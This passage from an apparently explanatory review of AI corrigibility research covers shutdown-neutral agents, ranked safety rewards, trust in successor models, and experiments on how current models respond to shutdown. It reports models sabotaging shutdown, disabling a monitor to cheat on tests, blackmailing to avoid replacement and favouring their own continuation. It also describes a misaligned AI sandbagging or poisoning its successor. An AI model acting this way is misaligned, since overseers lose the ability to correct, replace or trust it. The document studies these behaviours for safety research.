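This is encouraging because the models had learned only to vary run lengths, but the training also affected whether they would pay to change them. However, a neutral agent would never pay, and Cullen and colleagues found that Qwen still paid about 30% of the time. If each choice were independent, Qwen would make ten choices in a row without interfering with shutdown only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Making the models always take their most likely option would remove nearly all the interference in this test. Nobody has shown that the same training works on a leading model doing long tasks.

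There is also a theoretical argument that training will often produce the wrong preferences. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have performed perfectly in training. In some new situations, far more of these goals favour carrying on than shutting down, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that real systems do not generalise like this, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that the assumption is implausible. But training can still teach an agent a preference that is close to the intended one but differs when the stakes are high, and the experiments with small models can't rule this out.

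### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can be reckless because it ignores how its actions affect the chance of being shut down. Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes money for a user. It can earn $1 by working, with a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance of staying on to earn the same $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing brings in $1 more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early.

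Thornley replies that the agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about theft. People would only need to get its neutrality right on the first attempt, and could correct its other preferences later. This is an advantage if people notice the harm and can repair it, but not if the first reckless act is a disaster.

Thorstad thinks neutrality imposes too high a safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his example, a gridworld run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in five steps. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

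The random choice in this example should matter less outside training, where Thornley expects agents to compare options length by length. People who want the agent to keep working can also leave it on. But Thorstad's comparison fits the stealing example well, where the tax is $97 out of $100.

Another worry is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. If it has no preference between A and B, it might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

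A harder problem is that the agent may gain by acquiring preferences between lengths where it had none. Suppose it will face one of two situations, with equal probability. In one, a short run earns $10 and a long run $1. In the other, a short run earns $1 and a long run $10. If the agent chooses a length at random, it averages $5.50 at either length. If it commits in advance to choosing whichever length earns $10, it earns $10 at either length, and the chance of a long run is unchanged. The agent therefore prefers to make the commitment, and afterwards it behaves as if it had preferences between lengths. In the second situation, it might have to resist shutdown to keep the commitment.

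This is similar to the mechanical arm that an indifferent agent builds to press its button after bad news. In Thornley's version, an agent will earn $2 whatever happens, and an early coin toss decides whether it could later earn $3 more. If it could, there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would resist on its behalf and cut that chance to 20%. The robot doesn't change what the agent earns in a short run, which ends in shutdown, but it raises the average for a long run, which doesn't, from $2.50 to $3.33. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

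Thornley replies that the same agent would not spend resources to resist after the toss, so only commitments made in advance are dangerous. These take resources, and people can make them take more. A neutral agent would also choose the method that takes the fewest resources rather than spend more on secrecy, so people would probably notice. He argues similarly that copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and that training a capable successor without neutrality would be difficult and easy to notice.

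This is much less reassuring when the agent is an automated AI researcher. Training successors is its job, so it already has the computing power and permission, and changing a successor's preferences might take almost no extra resources.

### Shutting down only in some circumstances

Thorstad suggests a less demanding version of the shutdown problem, in which an agent must shut down on request, and must not prevent requests, only in specified circumstances. For arguments about human extinction, he takes these to be cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential.

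Thorstad also rejects a condition of Thornley's first theorem, that the agent has no objection to interfering with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes might not mind preventing a press that nobody had asked for, but it would mind preventing one that someone had explicitly requested. Thornley's doubts about training such an aversion still apply, but Thorstad thinks an agent could heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe without doing everything people want.

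The narrower requirement lets an agent ignore a toddler or finish an urgent operation, and it might avoid the loss of performance that comes with neutrality. It is enough for Thorstad's purpose of testing whether the shutdown problem supports claims of existential risk.

It is less suitable as a design rule. Operators would want to stop an agent that was cheating or copying itself long before they could show that a catastrophe would follow. Someone must also decide whether the circumstances apply. If the agent decides and misjudges the danger, it will refuse to stop when people most need it to. If the operators decide, the agent has to obey whenever they say the situation is serious enough, which is close to the general requirement that Thorstad wanted to avoid.

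### Ranking deference above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for combining incomplete preferences with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. In July 2025, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a design that ranks goods in a similar way. It replaces the agent's single reward with five, for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The rewards are weighted far enough apart that gains on a lower-ranked goal cannot make up for violating a higher-ranked one.

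For example, if perfect performance on the task earns 1 point and disobeying a command loses 10, no success at the task can justify disobedience. Nayebi proves that an agent scored this way defers in the partially observable off-switch game, where an agent with an ordinary reward may use its private information to bypass the person. He also bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each value only approximately.

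The ranking depends on how well each measure captures what it is meant to measure. An agent has to learn what counts as deference, and it might give a high score to answering every question politely while choosing which facts the operators see. Because deference outranks truthfulness, the agent would then put this mistaken idea of deference ahead of honesty.

Wider gaps between the weights also let smaller errors change the agent's choice. With a weight of 10 on deference, an error of just over 0.1 in its score outweighs everything the agent could achieve on the task, and with a weight of 1,000, an error of just over 0.001 is enough. An agent searching through many plans might therefore choose one mainly because the deference measure overrated it. The measure would also need a point at which the agent counts as deferential enough, or the agent might never get to the task.

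### Making updates free

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation (October 2025) keeps whatever goal the designers started with but changes how the agent is rewarded for accepting an update. The agent first predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent the update without losing any reward by doing so. If it accepts the update, this prediction determines its reward.

Suppose the agent would expect 80 units if it could keep its old goal without losing anything, but resisting the update would lose it 5. It gets 80 by accepting the update and 75 by resisting, so it accepts. This resembles the compensation in utility indifference, but Hudson trains the agent to care only about its immediate reward, so that it has no reason to inflate a prediction to gain more later. Hudson reports two gridworld experiments in which agents learned such goals and behaved as intended.

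The design needs accurate predictions. If the agent predicted only 70 in the example, it would do better to resist. The design also needs the agent to remain short-sighted, although the rewards it predicts may come from work that takes a long time. In its basic form, the transformation covers only one generation, because it removes the agent's reason to resist its own updates but does not require a successor to accept updates.

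### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that designers should make corrigibility the system's only goal. A system that also has another goal has a reason to look for cases in which deference conflicts with that goal. Harms's system would do useful work because its operators told it to, and would try to keep them able to understand and correct it. It would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and help them find the flaws.

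Harms's proposal avoids having to weigh deference against the task, but a fully deferential system serves whoever gives the orders. If a thief obtained the operators' credentials, or the operators wanted to seize power, the system would have no values of its own that gave it a reason to refuse. Designers could require several people to approve dangerous orders, or add a few absolute prohibitions. However, approval rules depend on the people who control them, and prohibitions bring back a second set of values that might conflict with correction. The proposal therefore replaces some of the risk of a misaligned system with the risk of misaligned operators.

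This approach also requires the system to interpret deference correctly in unfamiliar cases. For example, if an operator gives an order without understanding its consequences, the system would have to explain them without steering the decision, even though its choice of what to explain first could affect what the operator decides.

### Whether corrigibility is a stable target

Harms's proposal relies on an argument Paul Christiano made in 2017, that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. If the system wants to help its operators stay in control, it will tell them about its mistakes and help them repair it, including any flaws in its corrigibility. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers do not have to make the system perfectly corrigible at the start.

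Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the 2015 corrigibility paper, think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent. Planning well means finding ways around obstacles, and shutdown is an obstacle to almost any goal, so deference has to be an exception to the agent's ordinary reasoning in every situation. As the agent becomes more capable, it finds more situations that its training never covered and more ways to follow the exception literally while avoiding its effect.

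Thornley's theorems support part of their case by showing that ordinary, complete preferences push a patient agent towards interfering. But his proposal suggests that their conclusion is too general. A neutral agent can plan for the long term and still have no reason to give up resources for a longer run, except in the special cases already described. The failure to find a simple utility function for corrigibility may therefore have more to do with complete preferences than with capable agents.

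Christiano's argument depends heavily on what kind of flaw the system has. A system that is overconfident about chemistry but wants its operators to know the truth will probably help them correct it. One that has learned to seek their approval may hide bad news, including the fact that it hides things. A system that is wrong about who its operators are will help the wrong people modify it. The last two systems might look almost corrigible in tests, but their flaws interfere with the process meant to remove them.

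Neutrality alone doesn't give an agent the tendency to improve that Christiano describes, either. A neutral agent lets people shut it down and retrain it, but it has no particular reason to tell them they should. People would have to find its flaws themselves, which gets harder as its work gets harder to check.

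## Whether corrigibility survives self-modification

Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to build only corrigible successors. Utility indifference, which compensates an agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down, fails this requirement even if it works perfectly on the agent itself.

Suppose a successor is worth 100 units to the agent, and adding a shutdown button would use up 1 unit. The compensation makes the agent value the successor equally with or without a button, so it leaves the button out to save the unit, just as it left the safe stop out of its construction machinery. For the same reason, an agent rewriting itself would delete its own shutdown code if doing so saved a little effort.

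The agent is indifferent to the shutdown button, so a simple precaution might preserve it. If the company's training software includes the button automatically, and removing it would take 2 units of effort to save 1, the agent keeps it. But the precaution fails once the agent finds a buttonless design good enough to justify the effort, and an automated researcher's job is to find better designs.

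### When agents keep their goals

An agent that cared whether its successors were corrigible would have a reason to make them so. Omohundro argued that agents generally protect their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. In their model, an agent can replace its decision rule or its goals at any step, with no limit on what it can change.

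One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that gives it a new goal, one that is always fully satisfied. Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games if it played on, and would stop trying to win if it changed its goal. Whether it changes its goal depends on how it evaluates the future.

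| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of changing its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Changes its goal |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that the change would affect its play | 0.6 | 0.6 | Could do either |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the effect | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent will not change its goals if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, so safety no longer depends on how the agent breaks ties. It also doesn't require designers to punish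 self-modification, so the agent remains free to make useful changes, such as running faster with the same behaviour.

However, this protects corrigibility only if corrigibility is one of the agent's goals. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown can foresee that its successor will lack a shutdown button, but its current goals give it no reason to prevent this. An agent would also preserve any mistakes in its goals. If designers wanted a system to obey its operators but it learned to obey anyone who writes like them, it would pass on that rule just as carefully. A system that protects its goals from its own edits has the same reason to protect them from its operators, unless those goals already include accepting correction.

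The theorem also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. In 2020, Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed that it fails for agents that reason imperfectly. Such agents can perform worse and worse as they modify themselves, and aligned ones can gradually become misaligned.

### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent can foresee the effects of a rewrite only if it knows something about what its more capable successor will do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, changes its code only after proving that doing so will increase its expected utility. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether a line of successive agents could rely on proofs in this way. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that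 the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule, and might reason as follows:

1. The child will act only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the child does will be safe.

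The parent can confirm step 1 by inspecting the child's code, but it has to prove step 2 inside T, for actions it can't list in advance. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for a given action only if it also proves that the action is safe. So if T could prove step 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The parent therefore can't trust the child, a problem that LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency is the special case of Löb's theorem in which the statement is plainly false, such as 0 = 1.

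The parent can still approve a child that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system consist of the previous one plus the assumption that the previous one proves only truths. An agent that reasons in T₅₀ can approve a child that reasons in T₄₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₄₈, and so on. After 50 generations, the descendant reasons in T₀ and cannot approve any child this way. Each generation might be faster and better informed than its parent, but it has to use weaker mathematics.

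The fixed proof checker described earlier avoids this obstacle because people vouch for T from outside, so no agent has to prove the checker is trustworthy. But the agents can't replace T with a better system unless people approve it.

Researchers have also looked for ways for agents to trust their successors without outside support. The limited memory of real machines doesn't solve the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. One proposal leaves the number of remaining generations unspecified, so every agent in the line can use the same rule.

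Making trust too easy is also dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time it likes. If it trusts its child completely, it may do nothing because it concludes that the child will press the button. The child may reason the same way about its own child, so that no agent ever presses the button.

Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs may be more promising. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

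In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could trust a successor that it cannot simulate. If the agent could predict everything a cleverer successor would do, it would already be as clever. It therefore has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as its goals and how it checks its plans. They used formal proof as the best available model of such reasoning, though they doubted that real systems would rely on proof alone. Operators face the same difficulty when they have to approve a system whose individual decisions they can't follow.

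### Designs that pass corrigibility on

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation gives an agent that accepts an update the reward it would have received if it had refused the update and lost nothing by refusing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) extends this to successors and any other agents that the system creates. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive the operators' updates would never change which actions are best for the agent. A corrigible goal is recursively corrigible if any agents it gives the system a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

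Suppose an agent, judging by its original goal, values an incorrigible successor at 100 and a corrigible one at 80, because people will probably change the corrigible one's goal. Hudson calculates the reward as if the agent could refuse updates on its successor's behalf as well as its own, which raises the corrigible successor's value to 100. Hudson then subtracts a penalty from the reward for any action that creates an incorrigible successor. The penalty must exceed the difference in value between the best and worst available actions, so that no advantage of an incorrigible successor can outweigh it. If the values of those actions run from 0 to 100, the penalty must be more than 100.

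Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that it does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof requires the original goal to place no value on which goals agents have. The performance claim also requires that an action have the same consequences whatever the goal of the agent that takes it. Performance means success at the penalised goal, so it excludes the benefits lost by giving up incorrigible successors, which might matter a lot to a developer in a close race.

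The most demanding assumption is that the designers know which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible. Hudson does not fully define these actions, but suggests that for now designers could approximate them as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss a network that learns an incorrigible goal from training meant to teach a corrigible one. It is also hard to apply when thousands of agents each contribute some code or data to a new model.

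Hudson's experiments support the single-generation version of the method. Three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor was set to shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models were told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. The second set of instructions made the models accept shutdown, but they cheated about as often as under the first. None of the experiments had a model build a successor.

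*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that ranks deference to people above success at the task. The design requires every agent that the system starts to remain corrigible in all later rounds, so each new agent gets the same five rewards as its parent. This is realistic for helper agents, because a company's software can start each one with the same weights and settings. But developers can't copy values into a newly trained model this way. Even if they reuse the five rewards in training, the model may learn different values.

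Nayebi also proves a limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step at any point in T rounds. The chance is at most

error × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where the error combines flaws in the learned rewards and in the agent's planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights on the five rewards, and γ is the value the agent places on a reward one round from now relative to the same reward today. Because γ is below 1, each term is larger than the one before.

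The theorem's assumptions require γ to be very small. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1−γ), where M is the largest possible reward in one round. The smallest margin is at most the weight on the lowest-ranked safety goal, and M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, although Nayebi does not draw this conclusion. If γ is 0.1, the sum in brackets is 111 for three rounds and more than a billion for ten, so the limit for ten rounds is almost uninformative unless the error is minuscule. The true risk could be much lower than the limit, but the proof gives little assurance about a system that works for months and gives weight to the result.

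In the same paper, Nayebi considers what happens if an adversary can alter an agent arbitrarily, for example by overwriting its five rewards. He proves that no procedure can always determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem in the same way as the HaltHarm argument, and operators could again avoid this limit by rejecting every alteration they can't verify. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents so strictly.

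He proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps instead, and argues that this can be done efficiently over the thousands of tokens that current safety tests cover. But an altered agent could behave well throughout that period and break the rules on the next step. If the check relies on sampled runs, it also can't rule out very rare violations.

### What trained successors inherit

Today's models get their dispositions from training data, some of which earlier models write or select. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that data written by a model can pass on that model's traits even when they aren't visible in the data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

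Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. The danger is therefore greater when a company keeps improving one model than when it trains a new one from scratch. A tendency to accept correction might also spread this way, but the experiments did not test that.

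Agents can also pass unsafe behavior to later versions through written instructions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves both another agent and its own method of making improvements. Some of the practice tasks used websites with unverified security certificates. To complete them, the improving agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without this problem.

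Other studies in the survey measured how behaviour shifted after one or more updates.

| What researchers updated | Length of the study | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models, trained further on harmless data | One pass through the data | They complied with more harmful requests |
| A language model for news, retrained on generated text | 3 updates | Its political bias grew more than with real text |
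| Models that classify gender in photographs of faces | 10 generations | Gaps in accuracy between groups widened |

None of these studies measured whether a model would accept correction or shutdown. But they show that an update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, which is reason enough to retest corrigibility after each update. Updates can also make a model safer. In another study that Pu and colleagues cite, a model trained on tasks generated from a written specification of good behaviour became safer in tests and kept its general abilities, though this result covers only a single round of training.

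Tests of corrigibility may drift as well. In one experiment, a system revised its own evaluation criteria along with its skills. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, almost everything passed a measure of report quality. A corrigibility test that each generation could revise might fail in the same way, so operators need some tests that the system cannot change.

Selection could erode corrigibility much faster than random errors would. Suppose one candidate successor in 1,000 is incorrigible, and developers are twice as likely to keep an incorrigible candidate as a corrigible one because incorrigible candidates lose less work to interruptions. If each generation's candidates resemble the ones kept from the last, the odds of incorrigibility double with each generation. After ten generations, about half the candidates would be incorrigible, even though nobody wanted this.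 Developers could reverse the trend by selecting for corrigibility, if they can measure it.

Pu and colleagues found little evidence about long sequences of updates in which a system also revises the way it improves itself. Of the longer capability studies they list, one covers only 15 rounds of self-editing and another 100 rounds of search, and neither is comparable to 100 generations of newly trained models.

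### Whether a misaligned system would build a successor

A misaligned system that can't trust its successor may prefer not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the reasons people have to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering building one.

In his example, people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster, and learns to value casting. People who want paperclips would consider this an improvement, but the original AI now has a powerful rival for the metal it wants to bend. It couldn't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it understands no better than people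 do.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align a successor. He points out that most people can understand the argument for AI risk, while few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. If the choice were up to AI systems, he predicts, progress would level off at roughly human ability until they solved alignment. This would give people time to solve it first. If alignment is easier than improving AI, he thinks people would probably solve it soon anyway.

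Whether a system builds a successor should depend on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Suppose it values a successor that shares its goal at 100 and one that doesn't at 0. If it expects people to leave it running for years, it might value building nothing at 60, and would need at least a 60% chance that the successor will share its goal. If it expects people to replace it next month, it might value building nothing at 5, and a 6% chance would be enough. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them to risk building a successor that may not share their goals.

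A system might also solve the alignment problem, as Salib acknowledges. It could then improve itself without putting its goals at risk, and its successors would share those goals instead of people's. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. That is a small part of alignment, but the pause Salib hopes for could be short.

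A system may also help build a successor it doesn't want, because companies already instruct AI to do much of this work. A misaligned system that openly refused would reveal its misalignment and probably be retrained. It might instead do the work badly on purpose, or secretly steer the successor towards its own goals, which Chan and colleagues call poisoning the successor's development. The fear that Salib describes could therefore make a misaligned AI that does this research more dangerous.

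A system could also avoid the problem by making small improvements. Salib considers running the same system on faster hardware relatively low-risk. He warns that making copies could be riskier, because the copies would compete if each one valued only the metal that it bent itself.

Even a cautious system might accept some drift in its goals. Suppose each small change makes it 2% more effective but diverts 1% of the effort it still spends on its original goal to something it doesn't value. After 100 changes, only 37% of its effort would serve that goal, but it would be about seven times as effective, so it would achieve the goal about 2.7 times as well as before. People could not safely make the same trade with corrigibility, because greater ability does not compensate for a weaker tendency to accept correction.

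Progress has not levelled off since Salib wrote in 2024, even though AI now does much of the research. This doesn't refute him, because his argument covers systems that pursue their own goals, and current models may mostly follow instructions. He also warns that people could improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and such tools would have no reason to refrain.

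If a system did treat its successor as a threat to its goals, operators might be able to use it to look for flaws in the successor's design. It would have a good reason to report flaws that threatened those goals, but they might not be the flaws that threatened people.

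## How current models respond to being shut down

The arguments about corrigibility so far mostly concern idealised agents. Researchers have also tested what existing language models do when someone tries to stop them during a task. Most models stop most of the time, but several sometimes carry on, and researchers disagree about why.

### The maths-problem experiments

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, ran the best-known experiment on how models respond to shutdown. They reported results in 2025 and published *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* in 2026. Each model worked through a series of maths problems on a computer and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that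 they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, sometimes even when its instructions had warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted less often.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that ambiguous instructions explained the models' behavior. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

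| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

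The 7% covers only runs in which Gemini complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so the other 93% were not necessarily all sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. Gemini also sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown, so the clearer instructions specified how to comply as well as what took priority.

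OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would work in other settings.

### Self-preservation, zeal or confusion

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, wants to finish its task, or has misunderstood what its operators want. Rajamanoharan and Nanda favour the last explanation. The model was told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the discussion of the post, one defender of this explanation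 compared the model to an escape room player who hears that picking up a key will end the game early, and who might reasonably take the announcement as another puzzle.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a general wish to survive, and that they too thought the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task. They found that clearer instructions did not stop the resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own test and found that they worked less well than the instructions they had written themselves.

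The two teams therefore agree on quite a lot, and the remaining dispute is about how reassuring it is that the right wording can stop the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see the main danger as accidents caused by unclear instructions, which operators can reduce by telling a model what takes priority. One reader of their post objected that a model is already reasoning as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted if it works out that shutdown would interfere with its task. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning for now, but operators would have to anticipate and forbid every other unwanted action that might help with a task.

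I find the objection persuasive about this particular remedy.

Even a defender of the confusion explanation conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have been enough, because the situation was too odd for the model to infer that intent.

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models playing an assistant at a fictional company learned that a newer system would replace them. Most of the models blackmailed an executive even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement reportedly shared their priorities. Commitment to a task cannot easily explain this behavior. Anthropic suspected that it came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the set-up.

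### Swapping roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for this bias using 1,000 scenarios in which a company is considering a software upgrade. Each model saw the same test scores twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The paper counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, and replacing it when it played the new one.

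Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their position on switching systems in more than 40% of scenarios, depending on whether they played the old system or the new one. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the old system, models often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed as the new one. Reversals were most common when the new system was only slightly better.

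These models may have been arguing for the side they were given, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking each model to judge as an outsider. The models' verdicts as outsiders usually matched their verdicts as the new system, so most of the inconsistency came from their reluctance to be replaced when they were cast as the old one. But a model can play a reluctant employee without caring what happens to it. A low score is also ambiguous, because in a follow-up test Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores than its own.

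Explicit instructions helped here too, though less than in the maths test. Telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in one version, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version that reasons at length before answering.

In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues investigated cases in which models working as agents acted to preserve another model. Such behaviour would matter in a laboratory where AI systems monitor other AI systems, but it would not by itself reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly states that a small model's preference for continuing over stopping in its test does not demonstrate a goal of self-preservation.

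### Interrupting ordinary work

Critics can object that models in invented scenarios are responding to an obvious test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from recordings of agents at work. Its software cuts a recording short, inserts a request to stop, and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check whether a trusted operator signed the request. The software blocks any further work on the task, so the test records what a model tries to do. Elliott Thornley, who proposed the neutral agents described earlier, is one of the researchers.

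One study tested seven models on 50 bug-fixing tasks, 50 command-line tasks and 50 recordings of real developers working with a coding agent. It used six requests to stop and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models carried on, postponed or refused in 0.8% of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests on developer sessions.

The models differed most in the command-line tests. The table also shows what happened when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, and how many fake shutdown requests each model obeyed out of 32 that they hid in the data it was reading.

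| Model | Carried on, postponed or refused, with check | Did not give a valid stop, with check | Did not give a valid stop, without check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
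| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Biyani and colleagues' headline comparison exaggerates the benefit of the check. They count a reply that neither stops nor does any work, for example because its format is wrong, as non-compliant only when there is no check. When every reply without a valid stop is counted as non-compliant in both conditions, six of the seven models still do better with the check, but DeepSeek does much worse, perhaps because it struggled with the required format.

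A model might reasonably hesitate to obey a shutdown request, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Gemini nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one fake request but often failed to obey genuine ones that it could not verify.

The most common reason models gave for not stopping in the command-line tests was doubt about the request (39% of cases, mostly from Qwen). In another 22%, the model put its task first. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the bug-fixing tests, models gave no reason in just over half of their non-compliant replies.

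Doubt about whether the request was genuine cannot explain every case, because 61% of the non-compliant replies in the developer sessions came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some of these replies were probably mistakes, since in 18.5% of the developer-session cases with a recorded reason, the model accepted the shutdown but chose the option to postpone it. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the request said the task had been cancelled. This fits the explanation that models fail to comply out of zeal to finish the task, although the requests also differed in other ways.

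ShutdownMod only partly addresses the complaint that the tests are artificial. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The bug-fixing and command-line transcripts averaged about 0.95 or more. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave transcripts of real use from another collection. However, the developer sessions averaged only 0.43 before the shutdown exchange, so the exchange made them look much more like tests. The scores also do not show whether the tested models believed they were being tested.

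### What developers report

Developers' own safety reports, known as system cards, assess models more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

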